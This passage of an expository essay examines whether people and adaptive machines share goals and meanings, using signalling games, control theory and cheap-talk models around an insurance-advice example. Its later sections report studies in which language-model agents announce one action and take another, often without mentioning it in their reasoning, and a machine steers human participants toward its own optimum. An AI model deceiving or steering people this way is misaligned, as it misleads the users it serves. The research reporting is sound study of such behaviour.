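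The experiment shows that misreading someone's concepts can lead to misreading their goals, but it doesn't show what an observer will do with a correct reading. Rane and colleagues warn that a recommender system shouldn't conclude that a shopper likes expensive goods if she just hasn't noticed a cheaper alternative. If a system working for her correctly infers that she hasn't noticed the alternative, it will show it to her. The insurance program on commission would instead have a reason to leave the standard policy off the first page. In assistance games, the designer settles whose goals the machine serves beforehand, by making its task to serve the person's reward.

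More recent work on concepts relies on conversation instead of observation. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) uses the running example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person has bold shapes and little text in mind, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. The framework describes each side's interpretation as a "frame", which lists the features that matter, their preferred values, how they depend on each other, and what to optimise. The two sides then repair differences between their frames directly. For example, the person might add that the amount of text matters, or suggest thinking of a children's museum instead of a birthday invitation. The framework is close to Pask's idea of agreement on meaning, but it records in more detail where two interpretations differ.

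Since the frame includes what to optimise, it could in principle record a difference in goals. The insurance program's commission would belong there. But Subramonyam and colleagues don't assume that the frame an AI system presents accurately shows its internal state. A customer could therefore repair every difference she sees without discovering the commission.

### Coordinating without being understood

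Partners who share a goal may still fail to share meanings, though a common world usually makes sharing meanings easier. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes aligning a concept as passing on a small "seed", which grows into the intended concept because both agents encounter the same phenomena. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without a common world.

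Their simulated agents played a signalling game from separate rooms. In each round, the sender saw a state, red or green, and sent a signal. The receiver saw only the signal and either opened or closed a switch. One action was correct for each state, and both agents got +1 if the receiver chose it and −1 if not, so their interests were identical. Neither knew the rule, and the sender never saw what the receiver did. The sender kept a running total of the reward for each pairing of state and signal, and the receiver did the same for each pairing of signal and action. Both came to prefer the pairings with the highest totals.

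Suppose that red requires an open switch and green a closed one. With invented names and signals, two agents might end up like this:

| | Signal sent for red | Signal sent for green | Action on "ba" | Action on "du" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | "ba" | "du" | Closes | Opens |
| **Ben** | "du" | "ba" | Opens | Closes |

When Ann sees red, she sends "ba", and Ben correctly opens the switch. When Ben sees red, he sends "du", and Ann correctly opens the switch. They never make a mistake, even though "ba" means red when Ann sends it and green when Ben does. If Ann assumed that Ben used the signals as she does, she would wrongly conclude that red requires a closed switch.

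This happened often. Kondylidis and colleagues ran each set-up 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds for the agents to settle into a code and another 10,000 with new partners. They also counted how often the receiver did what the sender would have done on getting the same signal. The averages were:

| First phase | Reward at the end | Receiver acted as the sender would have | Reward after the second phase |
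|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all pairs interact | 0.99 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Three agents, two of whom never interact | 0.99 | 50% | 0.71 |

In about 40 per cent of the two-agent runs, the receiver always acted as the sender would have, and in another 40 per cent it never did. The reward was perfect in both groups, and the difference affected it only when a third agent joined. For example, a newcomer who hears "ba" should open the switch if Ann sent it and close it if Ben did, but the agents keep a single record for each signal, regardless of sender. Average reward after the second phase was 0.80, or about one mistake in every ten rounds. Three agents who all interact from the start can't settle into a code that depends on the sender in this way, because each has to interpret two others at once.

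In one cell of the first section's insurance table, goals agreed but meanings did not, and the program corrected its mistake because a bad fit earned nothing. This works only if the misreading leads to a bad recommendation. Suppose the program takes "fully covered" to mean whatever most of the customer's neighbours buy, and most of them buy the standard policy, which happens to suit her. She gets the right cover, the operator gets its fee, and nobody has a reason to look for a mistake. The error may surface only when she inherits €30,000 and needs less insurance, but the program still recommends what her neighbours have.

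Kondylidis and colleagues suggest that two agents who want to be sure they share meanings should start with a third agent, who can leave later. The customer could similarly ask a friend with different savings to try the program. The friend might expose a misreading of "fully covered" but would be less likely to discover a commission, since the program can restate her needs as accurately as it restated the customer's.

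## Does a stable coupling show that goals agree?

The insurance customer might judge the program by their dealings over the years instead of by what it tells her. She renews the same policy every January without complaint, and the program stops suggesting changes. This stability does not by itself show that the arrangement meets both her goals and the program's.

This conclusion would be partly justified for a single learner. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden note in *The Stability of Human/Machine Learning Dynamics* that when one agent improves its performance step by step, any stable state it ends in is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would help. They add that no similar guarantee holds for several agents when each one's result depends on what the others do.

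### Two heaters and one temperature

Suppose it is 0 degrees outside and a room has two heaters. A person adjusts one by hand, and a program adjusts the other. Write *u*₁ for the degrees that the person's heater adds to the room and *u*₂ for the degrees that the program's heater adds. Ignoring the time the room takes to warm up, the temperature is

*x* = *u*₁ + *u*₂

The person prefers a temperature *r*₁, and the program has the setting *r*₂. Each keeps changing its own heater for as long as *x* differs from its own preferred temperature:

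rate of change of *u*₁ = *k*₁(*r*₁ − *x*)

rate of change of *u*₂ = *k*₂(*r*₂ − *x*)

The number *k* is the **gain**, or how fast a controller responds to an error of one degree. Adding the two lines gives the rate of change of the temperature:

rate of change of *x* = *k*₁(*r*₁ − *x*) + *k*₂(*r*₂ − *x*)

The temperature comes to rest when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

*x*\* = (*k*₁*r*₁ + *k*₂*r*₂) / (*k*₁ + *k*₂)

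The room's resting temperature is the average of the two preferred temperatures, weighted by the gains. If the person prefers 20 degrees with a gain of 1, and the program is set to 24 degrees with a gain of 9, the room rests at (20 + 216)/10 = 23.6 degrees.

The heaters, however, do not come to rest. At 23.6 degrees the room is 3.6 degrees too warm for the person, who turns the first heater down by 3.6 degrees an hour. It is 0.4 degrees below the program's setting, so the program turns the second heater up by 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 degrees an hour. The two changes cancel. If both heaters start at 11.8, the afternoon goes like this:

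| Hours | Person's heater adds | Program's heater adds | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.8 | 11.8 | 23.6 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 15.4 | 23.6 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 22.6 | 23.6 |
| 3.3 | 0 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

After about 3.3 hours the person's heater is off, and a heater cannot cool a room. The program raises the temperature the last 0.4 degrees, to 24, within minutes. The room then stays at 24 and the heaters' output stops changing too, but the room is four degrees warmer than the person wants.

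The room ends at the program's target because the person's heater reaches its limit first. If the program's heater could add no more than 18 degrees, it would reach that limit after about 1.7 hours, while the person's heater was still adding 5.6 degrees. The person would keep turning theirs down until it added only 2 degrees, and the room would end at 20 degrees, even though the program has nine times the gain. Gain therefore determines where the temperature rests while both sides can still adjust their heaters, but the final temperature depends on which heater reaches its limit first.

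A person might also shrug at 23.6 degrees and leave the heater alone. The room then goes to 24 even sooner.

### What an observer of the room would conclude

William Powers analysed this kind of conflict in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the founding book of **perceptual control theory**, which holds that people act to keep what they perceive close to an internal setting. In a passage that the blog post *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes at length, he defines conflict as an encounter between two systems that try to control the same quantity at different levels, so their outputs must push in opposite directions. He adds that the better the control systems, the more violent the conflict. This is true of the heaters too. If both gains are ten times higher, the room still rests at 23.6 degrees, but the heaters now move apart by 36 degrees an hour, and the person's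 heater is off after 20 minutes.

The quantity can also be a distance. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken gives the example of Romeo, who controls his distance from Juliet. Suppose Juliet prefers to stand a little further apart than he does. As Romeo steps forward, Juliet steps back, and the distance between them settles at a constant value between the two they prefer. They keep moving across the stage together until Juliet reaches the wall.

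An observer who reads only the thermometer cannot tell the two quarrelling heaters from two that are both set to 23.6. Opening a window does not help, because the temperature dips and comes back. With the numbers above, the equation for the temperature reduces to

rate of change of *x* = 10(23.6 − *x*)

which describes a single controller with a gain of 10 and a setting of 23.6. By the cybernetic definition, the pair has a goal, although neither the person nor the program has that goal. The sociologist Kent McClelland studied this effect in groups under the name **collective control**. People who disagree about where some quantity should be can still hold it steady between them, often at a level that none of them would choose. IAPCT (2023), a volume on perceptual control theory, has a phrase for the combined system, the "giant virtual controller".

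Perceptual control theory is controversial as a theory of psychology. A reviewer in The Psychologist wondered whether it was a scientific revolution or a radical but hollow idea with a cult-like following. The result about the heaters doesn't depend on the answer, since it requires only two controllers that keep correcting their errors.

The blog post on Powers gives another example, a game of "hot and cold" with two hidden targets. Harry is blindfolded. John is guiding him to a red ball, and Frank is guiding him to a green one on the other side of the room. Both guides call "warmer" while Harry walks towards the midpoint between the balls, and "colder" once he has crossed the line joining them. If Harry can't tell their voices apart, he reaches neither ball, even though someone who heard only the calls would think that John and Frank agreed about everything.

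The observer of the room has two better tests than watching the thermometer. The first is to watch the heaters. If their outputs keep moving apart while the temperature stays still, that is a sign of conflict. The second is to hold one heater's output fixed. Fixing the person's heater moves the room to 24 degrees, and fixing the program's moves it to 20. If the settings matched, the temperature would not change. The insurance customer could run a similar test by not turning down extras for a year, as long as she can cancel, and seeing which policy she ends up with.

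### Couplings that escalate

In the room, the struggle is hidden because only the heaters run away. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson described couplings in which the visible behaviour runs away too. In the 1930s he studied the Iatmul people of the Sepik River in New Guinea and coined the term **schismogenesis**, from the Greek for "creation of division". It describes how groups drive each other further apart by reacting to each other. In the symmetrical form, each side answers with more of the same, so one group's boast brings a bigger boast from the other. In the complementary form, the two sides behave differently and each side's behaviour encourages the other's, as when one person's bossiness makes another more submissive, which invites more bossiness.

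Whether such a loop escalates depends on how strongly each side reacts. If every boast is 20 per cent bigger than the one before, the tenth reply is about six times the size of the first boast. If every reply is 20 per cent smaller, the tenth is about a tenth of the size. Each rival may have the same goals in both cases, so the amount of escalation doesn't measure how far apart their goals are.

A coupling can escalate even when people's goals don't conflict. Suppose a couple share an electric blanket with separate controls, and someone has swapped the controls by mistake. He feels cold and turns his control up, which warms her side. She feels hot and turns hers down, which cools his side, so he turns his up further. Both want the same moderate warmth, and each could have it without making the other uncomfortable, but he ends up too cold and she ends up too hot. We therefore can't be sure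 whether goals agree just from knowing whether a coupling is stable.

Complementary schismogenesis is easier to overlook because it can be quiet. A tenant who accepts each rent increase without protest may encourage the landlord to ask for more next time, but their letters stay polite, unlike those in the quarrel about the boiler.

### Is survival enough?

Maturana's structural coupling describes two systems that have come to fit each other, but in *Biology of Language*, Maturana (1978) sets a modest standard for fit. A system that can change its structure keeps interacting with its surroundings, and the interactions select structures that let it go on operating there "without disintegration". In his account, a system that does not stay coupled to its surroundings disintegrates. The same standard applies when the surroundings include another such system.

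A protection racket meets Maturana's definition. Every Friday a gang collects €100 from a baker. The baker raises the price of bread a little, and the gang learns how much it can take without closing the shop. After a few years each has adapted to the other, and both are still in business. The baker's dealings with the miller who sells him flour also meet the definition. Telling the two relationships apart requires comparing how the baker would do without each partner, which the definition does not include. He would be €100 a week better off without the gang, but he would have nothing to bake without the miller.

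He left purposes out because he held that the structure of a system at a given moment determines what it does, although an observer can always describe its behaviour in terms of purpose or value. His example is a pilot who lands in fog by instruments alone. When friends congratulate him on a wonderful landing, the pilot replies that he only kept some readings in a certain order. This is a coherent position for a biologist who wants to explain how organisms work, but it means that calling two systems coupled doesn't show that they are cooperating.

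In a later text, Dávila and Maturana write that mutual respect and collaboration depend on what people consciously choose to conserve in their way of living. So in Maturana's view, people add respect to a coupling by choosing it.

Maturana's idea that outside events are only triggers may offer limited reassurance about machines. It implies that no machine could dictate how a person changes, but a machine can try different triggers and keep the ones that produce the behaviour its goal requires.

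### People coupled to a machine with its own costs

Experiments with people support the heater calculation. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Pairs of people mostly settled at a **Nash equilibrium**, a point where neither player can do better by changing alone. A single person playing both roles of the same game, one with each hand, bore the consequences of both and found the cooperative solutions.

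The closest test of a person coupled to a machine comes from Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. They recruited 20 people for each of three experiments through the online platform Prolific, paid them $2 each, and showed them a black bar in a web browser. The participants had to keep the bar as small as possible by moving a cursor left or right. A program chose a second number, which they could not see, and the height of the bar depended on both. With *h* for the position of the cursor and *m* for the program's number, the person's cost was

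*c*H = ½*h*² + (7/30)*m*² − (1/3)*hm* + (2/15)*h* − (22/75)*m* + 12/125

and the bar showed the square root of this, which made small differences easier to see. The program worked to reduce a cost of its own:

*c*M = ½*m*² + *h*² − *hm*

Chasnov and colleagues chose the formulas so that the two sides' interests were neither identical nor completely opposed, and so that different ways of playing would lead to different resting points. Putting each point into the formulas gives these costs:

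| Point | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the person | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| The person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each predicts the other's responses | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Best for the machine | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine changed *m* step by step in whatever direction lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. There were 14 trials of 40 seconds. At the slowest setting, the machine did not adapt and held *m* at −0.2, and the participants settled close to the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, it copied the cursor at once, so that *m* = *h*. Substituting this into the person's cost gives 0.4*h*² − 0.16*h* + 0.096, which is lowest at *h* = 0.2, and the participants settled there. Game theorists call this a **Stackelberg equilibrium**,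 in which one side leads and takes the other's response into account. The person's cost fell from 0.144 at the slowest setting to 0.080 at the fastest, while the machine's cost stayed the same. The result at the slowest setting is less impressive because the experimenters had fixed the machine's number at its Nash value, and the participants only had to find the best reply.

In the second experiment, the machine tried to learn how people responded to it. It played two 20-second trials that differed by a constant added to *m*, measured how much the participant's cursor shifted, and worked out its best reply to someone who responds that way. It repeated this ten times. The participants adapted as well, and play moved towards the point at which each side correctly predicts how the other responds. The final actions still differed measurably from that point, but the way each side responded to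 the other no longer did. By the formulas, the person's cost is lower at this point than at the one where the machine started, but the machine's cost is more than twice as high, so learning to predict the person left the machine worse off.

**Third experiment.** Here the machine varied the strength of its own response. It set *m* = *Lh*, tried two slightly different values of *L* in a pair of trials, compared its own costs, and moved *L* in the better direction. It again had ten such pairs. Substituting *m* = *Lh* into the person's cost gives

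(½ − *L*/3 + 7*L*²/30)*h*² + (2/15 − 22*L*/75)*h* + 12/125

This is the valley the participant explores with the cursor. At *L* = 1, where the machine started, the lowest point lies at *h* = 0.2. At *L* = 5/11, the middle term vanishes and the lowest point lies at *h* = 0, where the machine's cost is also lowest. The machine moved play close to its own optimum by repeatedly adjusting *L* and measuring its own cost, without needing the person's formula.

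By the end, a participant who moved the cursor away from the middle would have seen the bar grow. So participants were doing the best they could, but the machine set what the best would be. Maturana's remark about triggers doesn't rule out this kind of steering, since each participant responded in their own way and the machine used that response.

Whether this was exploitation depends, as with the baker, on what would have happened otherwise, which no one could tell from the bar or the participant's behaviour. The person's cost rose by a fifth from the start of the experiment, from 0.080 to 0.096, but both sides had lower costs than at the Nash equilibrium, where the person's is 0.144. The participants seem to have been fairly content. On a scale from −10 to 10, their median rating was −4 for frustration and −6 for their own performance, where −10 meant perfect. These figures pool 120 people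 from several versions of the experiments, so they don't show how those whom the machine steered felt about it.

### How far the results reach

The steering also worked when the machine started from a different policy, when the experimenters moved its preferred point to various places on a small grid, and when they used cost functions of a different form. Chasnov and colleagues published the work in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

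The word "converges" slightly overstates the evidence for where play ended. In the third experiment, the final actions did not differ significantly from the machine's optimum, but with 20 people and *P*-values of 0.06 and 0.07, a larger sample might have shown a difference. The final value of *L* still differed from the predicted value.

The task was also far simpler than most dealings between people and machines. The participants controlled one number for 10 to 14 minutes, tried to minimize a cost function that someone else had prescribed, and could neither talk to the machine nor see what it did. Chasnov and colleagues note that a person could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about its policies in turn, though the machine could then go a level higher. They did not see this happen. These experiments cannot show what changes when one side can model the other far better.

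The pattern can hold even when more numbers are involved. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) re-examined the effect of the machine's speed, and Isa (2024) reported simulations with 64 numbers on the person's side and 128 on the machine's. Slow machines again ended near the Nash equilibrium and fast ones near the Stackelberg equilibrium. A choice among a few options is different. In the bar task, a small change in *L* moves the bottom of the valley a little, so the machine can make progress through small adjustments. But a customer choosing among three insurance policies keeps the same choice until some argument makes her switch. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) describes the leader's problem in games of this kind as discontinuous and much harder to learn.

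For assistive devices, it can help to examine what the person contributes as well as the result. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people did a tracking task with a machine that estimated from their movements how much they cared about position. The estimate rose and levelled off within about 15 seconds when they took an active part, and dropped and stayed low when they were passive. Both states were steady, but the estimate distinguished them.

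In a follow-up, the Washington group gave the machine the same cost as the person. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, asked 140 people to keep a circle as small as possible. This time the machine knew neither the cost nor its lowest point, and could only watch what people did. In the simplest version the cost was ½*h*² + ½*m*², which is lowest when both numbers are zero. The machine guessed where the lowest point was and ran two trials per round:

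1. It held *m* at its guess, say 0.5. The best reply is *h* = 0, and the machine took this as its new guess for *h*.
2. It let *m* follow the cursor. If its old guess for *h* was 0.4, it played *m* = (*h* − 0.4) + 0.5. The circle is then smallest at *h* = −0.05, where *m* = 0.05, and the machine took 0.05 as its new guess for *m*.

With ideal replies, the guess for *m* would then halve every round. The actual machine's guesses converged in the same way, including in versions where one or both sides controlled two numbers. Isa and colleagues say a key limitation is that they prescribed the cost themselves, so they knew both sides shared it.

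A person at a screen would not know this. In both studies, people received the same instruction and ended up with a shape they could not make any smaller by moving the mouse. The circle could shrink to nothing, while the bar stopped shrinking before that point when the machine achieved its goal, but participants could not tell how small the bar could have been with a different machine.

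## What happens to shared meaning when a speaker gains by misleading?

The people in those experiments could not talk to the machine. If it could have told them how small the shape might get, they would have had to decide whether to believe it. Game theorists study this problem with models in which one side knows something and sends a message, and the other side acts on it. In these models, the listener may learn very little even if the two sides share a language perfectly.

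### Signals between partners with the same interests

The philosopher David Lewis described **signalling games** in 1969 to explain how signs can acquire meanings by convention, without an earlier language in which to agree on them. Suppose a crane operator can't see the ground. A worker below can see whether the load has to go left or right, and he has a red flag and a blue flag. If he waves red for left and blue for right, and the operator moves the load accordingly, neither can do better by changing only his own behaviour. The reverse code works equally well. But the pair could also get stuck with no code, if the worker waves red whatever he sees and the operator ignores the flags and always moves the load left. They are then right half the time, and neither can improve on that alone.

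Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, asked whether players could find a working code without reasoning about each other. The worker might keep one urn for "left" and one for "right", each containing a red and a blue ball. He draws a ball from the urn that matches what he sees and waves the flag of that colour. If the load goes the right way, he puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. The operator does the same with an urn for each colour of flag. When the two directions are equally likely, this crude learning ends in one of the two working codes with probability 1. The simulated agents of Kondylidis and colleagues learned in much the same way, by keeping running totals of their rewards.

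Skyrms also looked at partners whose interests only partly agree. For example, a car pulls to one side because its brake pads, brake discs or tyres are worn. Each cause is equally likely, and only the mechanic knows which it is. With invented scores, both the driver and the mechanic get 0 if the repair misses the fault. Otherwise, the driver gets 10 for replacing only the worn part and 8 for replacing both pads and discs when only one of them is worn. The mechanic gets 10 for a set of tyres or for pads and discs together, and 2 for pads or discs alone.

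The mechanic can then say "tyres" when the tyres are worn and "brakes" otherwise. When the driver hears "brakes", replacing both parts gets her 8, while guessing which one to replace gets her 5 on average. So she replaces both, and the mechanic has no reason to be more specific. Everything he says is true, but Skyrms counted such signals as deceptive because "brakes" makes the driver think worn discs are more likely even when the discs are fine, and the mechanic gains from this at her expense.

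If interests are completely opposed, as in hide-and-seek, no stable code can carry useful information, because the hider would do better to change any signals that helped the seeker. But Elliott Wagner showed in 2012 that evolving populations in such a game may never reach a stable state, and that their signals can carry some information when they don't.

### Three grades of cover

The insurance program uses ordinary language, so the customer doesn't have to learn its signals. Its messages are **cheap talk**, meaning that the program gives up nothing by sending them and the customer cannot check them. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that cheap talk does not commit the sender to anything. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk from costly signals, which are credible because of what the sender gives up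 to send them, and from persuasion by a sender who commits in advance to a policy on what to reveal.

The standard model of cheap talk between partners with partly different interests comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected some mistakes in the proof without having to change the theorem.

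For the insurance case, let *t* be the cover the customer needs, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means €30,000, the most the operator sells. The program has calculated *t* from a database of claims. The customer knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. She hears the program's message and buys an amount of cover *a*. Her loss is (*a* − *t*)², so she wants to buy exactly *t*. The program's loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so it steers her towards *t* + *b*. The **bias** *b* is positive because the operator earns more on a larger policy, but limited because a customer who notices that she has far too much cover will cancel. Suppose *b* is 0.05, or €1,500.

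If the program named a figure and she took it at face value, the program would do best to add €1,500 to her real need. But she knows about the bias, so she subtracts €1,500, and the program then does best to add €3,000. Each larger correction gives the program reason to add more, so she can't rely on any exact figure.

She can rely on a few broad grades, such as "low", "medium" and "high", if their boundaries are in the right places. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the derivation for this version of the model:

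1. Suppose a grade runs from *t*ⱼ₋₁ to *t*ⱼ. When she hears it, every value in that range is equally likely, so she buys the midpoint, *a*ⱼ = (*t*ⱼ₋₁ + *t*ⱼ)/2.
2. At the boundary *t*ⱼ, the program must do equally well with the grade below and the grade above. If it did better with the grade above, it would also do better by overstating needs that lie just below the boundary. Its ideal therefore has to be halfway between the two purchases: *t*ⱼ + *b* = (*a*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ₊₁)/2.
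3. Putting the midpoints into this equation gives *t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ = (*t*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ₋₁) + 4*b*, so each grade is wider than the one below it by 4*b*.
4. If the lowest grade has width *w*, then *N* grades have widths *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on. Together they must fill the scale, so *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.
5. The width *w* has to be positive, which requires 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three grades and 1.2 for four, so she can believe at most three. The lowest has a width of (1 − 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.133, and the boundaries lie at about 0.133 and 0.467. In euros:

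| Message | Cover she needs | Cover she buys |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | €0 to €4,000 | €2,000 |
| "Medium" | €4,000 to €14,000 | €9,000 |
| "High" | €14,000 to €30,000 | €22,000 |

Suppose a customer needs €13,000 and the program's ideal is that she buys €14,500. "Medium" leads her to buy €5,500 less than that ideal and "high" €7,500 more, so the program does best with "medium", which is true. If the grades were three equal bands of €10,000, the true grade would not always be the program's best choice. A customer who needs €9,500 belongs in the lowest band, and the true grade would lead her to buy €5,000. The program's ideal for her is €11,000, and "medium" would get closer to it by leading her to buy €15,000. She would soon learn that "medium" includes people who belong in the band below.

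For her, the average squared error within a grade is its width squared, divided by 12. Weighting each grade by how often it occurs gives (0.133³ + 0.333³ + 0.533³)/12 ≈ 0.016. With no message at all, she would always buy €15,000 of cover, and the figure would be 1/12 ≈ 0.083. The square roots give a typical error of about €3,800 with the three grades and €8,700 with no message. The same formulas work for other biases:

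| Bias *b* | In euros | Most grades she can believe | Her typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | €300 | 7 | €1,700 |
| 0.04 | €1,200 | 4 | €3,400 |
| 0.05 | €1,500 | 3 | €3,800 |
| 0.08 | €2,400 | 3 | €4,900 |
| 0.12 | €3,600 | 2 | €5,600 |
| 0.25 or more | €7,500 or more | 1 | €8,700 |

At a bias of 0.25 or more, the program is left with a single grade, which covers the whole scale and so conveys nothing. A seller who always earns more from a bigger policy and never loses a customer over it also conveys nothing, because he would say "high" to everyone. The numbers in the table are upper limits. Fewer grades are always possible, down to **babbling**, in which the messages are unrelated to the facts and the listener rightly ignores them.

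In every row but the last, the operator's typical error is larger than the bias that causes it. If she could rely on exact figures, her loss would be 0 and the program's would be *b*² = 0.0025. With three grades, her loss is about 0.016 and the program's is about 0.018. Both would be better off if the program could commit to telling the truth, but cheap talk is by definition not binding.

A customer who has never heard of commissions and buys whatever amount of cover the program gives would end up with only €1,500 too much. By this measure, she does better than the customer who knows about the bias and relies on the three grades. She could do even better by subtracting €1,500 from the program's figure. But once customers start doing that, the program gains by giving higher figures.

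The customer has no good reason to believe a more precise statement, because the program would gain by making it even if it were false. None of this comes from a problem with the language. The customer and the program use "€12,300" to mean the same thing and match each grade to the same range, and either could derive the boundaries.

### What the model assumes

The customer in the model knows the exact size of the bias, but a person who opens the chat window for the first time doesn't know whether the operator earns a flat fee or 20 per cent. This uncertainty also makes an honest program less useful, because users can't tell its exact figures from those of a biased one.

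The model also has only one round, so the program can't gain or lose a reputation. The customer can't get a second opinion or look at the database.

Finally, the model assumes that the sender does not mind lying. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a penalty for misstating the facts. This leads to inflated language, in which senders whose true value is low or middling overstate it in a way that a listener can correct for. At the top of the scale there is no room to exaggerate, so senders with different values all make the same claim. In the insurance case, the customer could then work out her need fairly exactly if it was small, but not if it was close to €30,000.

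### People in the laboratory

People tell more of the truth than Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, found that senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and that receivers relied on the messages more than they should have in theory. Yet average payoffs were very close to the theory's predictions. In other experiments too, people revealed less as their interests diverged, but researchers have rarely seen subjects divide the scale into grades. Instead, many senders state a number somewhat too high.

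This need not be due to honesty. Some economists explain it by how many steps ahead people think. The most naive sender states the truth, and a slightly more calculating one adds the bias because he expects the listener to believe him. A listener one step ahead subtracts it. In the insurance case, someone who needs €10,000 might claim €11,500 or €13,000, and a listener who correctly guesses how many steps ahead the sender is thinking can recover the original figure. Only a sender who thought through endless such steps would arrive at the equilibrium.

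A replication with subjects in Taiwan, reported in *Cheap Talk Games*, fits this explanation. The subjects played a game with five possible states of the world and a simpler one with three. They revealed more than the equilibrium predicts in both games, but came closer to it in the simpler one, where it is easier to think ahead. Conscience alone would not easily explain this difference, since there is no obvious reason for it to weaken when there are fewer states.

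Most of these experiments let senders choose only from a list of numbers, which might itself encourage exaggeration. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes a test in which senders could write freely. They still exaggerated and revealed more than predicted. Free text made outcomes more efficient, though senders gained more from it than receivers did.

### Language models as biased advisers

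Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in the game. Each time, the model was given *t*, *b* and the payoffs, and wrote one short message. A statistical decoder, fitted to each model's messages, replaced the customer and estimated *t*. The researchers logged 39,569 messages. They left Llama-3.3-70B out of the pooled results because it broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.

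Left to themselves, the models typically stated *t* + *b* and didn't use grades. A model given a need of 0.40 and a bias of 0.04 would answer 0.44. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models' pooled score was 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. Instructing the models to maximise their own payoff rather than stressing honesty made hardly any difference.

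The researchers then told the models how many grades the equilibrium has. The four models built for step-by-step reasoning now named a correct grade in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. So some models can produce the equilibrium but do not use it without this hint. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have recalled the formula from their training data.

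The models also had nothing to gain from vagueness, because the decoder had learned each model's habits and subtracted the bias. A model that stated *t* + *b* lost only *b*², while one that used grades lost more. A person reading the same messages might not subtract the bias, and at a bias of 0.12 would then buy €3,600 too much cover. The results are therefore weak evidence that such models make honest advisers.

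*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies promises about the sender's own actions. Nine models broke their promises in about 57 per cent of cases, mostly without mentioning in their written reasoning that they were doing so. But the researchers had assigned the promises, so the models hadn't chosen to make them.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models chose their own announcements. In one of the six games, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but they each get 3 points if everyone orders the cheap one and only 2 if nobody does. Agents running GPT-5.2 broke their word 97 per cent of the time, announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and earned 2 points each. Agents running Llama-4-Maverick broke theirs 98 per cent of the time, but they announced the expensive dish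 and ordered the cheap one, so they earned almost 3. Anyone who noticed this pattern could have predicted their orders almost every time by taking "expensive" to mean "cheap".

The rate of broken promises is therefore a poor measure of who gets hurt. It also varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game and broke it 62 per cent of the time in another. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. All the agents could read the announcements, but they had different expectations about whether announcements would be kept.

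### Programs that learn to talk

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that, unlike a language model, starts without a language and has to learn one from its payoffs. The sender keeps an estimate of how well each message works for each value of *t* and usually sends the best one, but occasionally tries another. The receiver always knows the sender's current habits and gives the best response to them.

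With no bias, even a sender that started out babbling learned a code that gave both sides at least 98 per cent of what they could gain from full information. With a bias, the code kept changing. The highest values of *t* shared one message, and almost every value below them had its own, but the sender kept gaining by using the message for the next value up. That message then covered lower values too, so the receiver responded with a smaller purchase, and senders with higher values switched to other messages. Job references can change in the same way. If referees call mediocre candidates "good", employers learn to discount the word, and referees have to call good candidates "excellent".

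In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, this constantly changing language gave the receiver more information than the best stable one could, and both sides earned more. However, the receiver in the model learns of every change immediately, while a customer who buys insurance once a year would certainly learn of changes late. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who learned of changes late would get less information.

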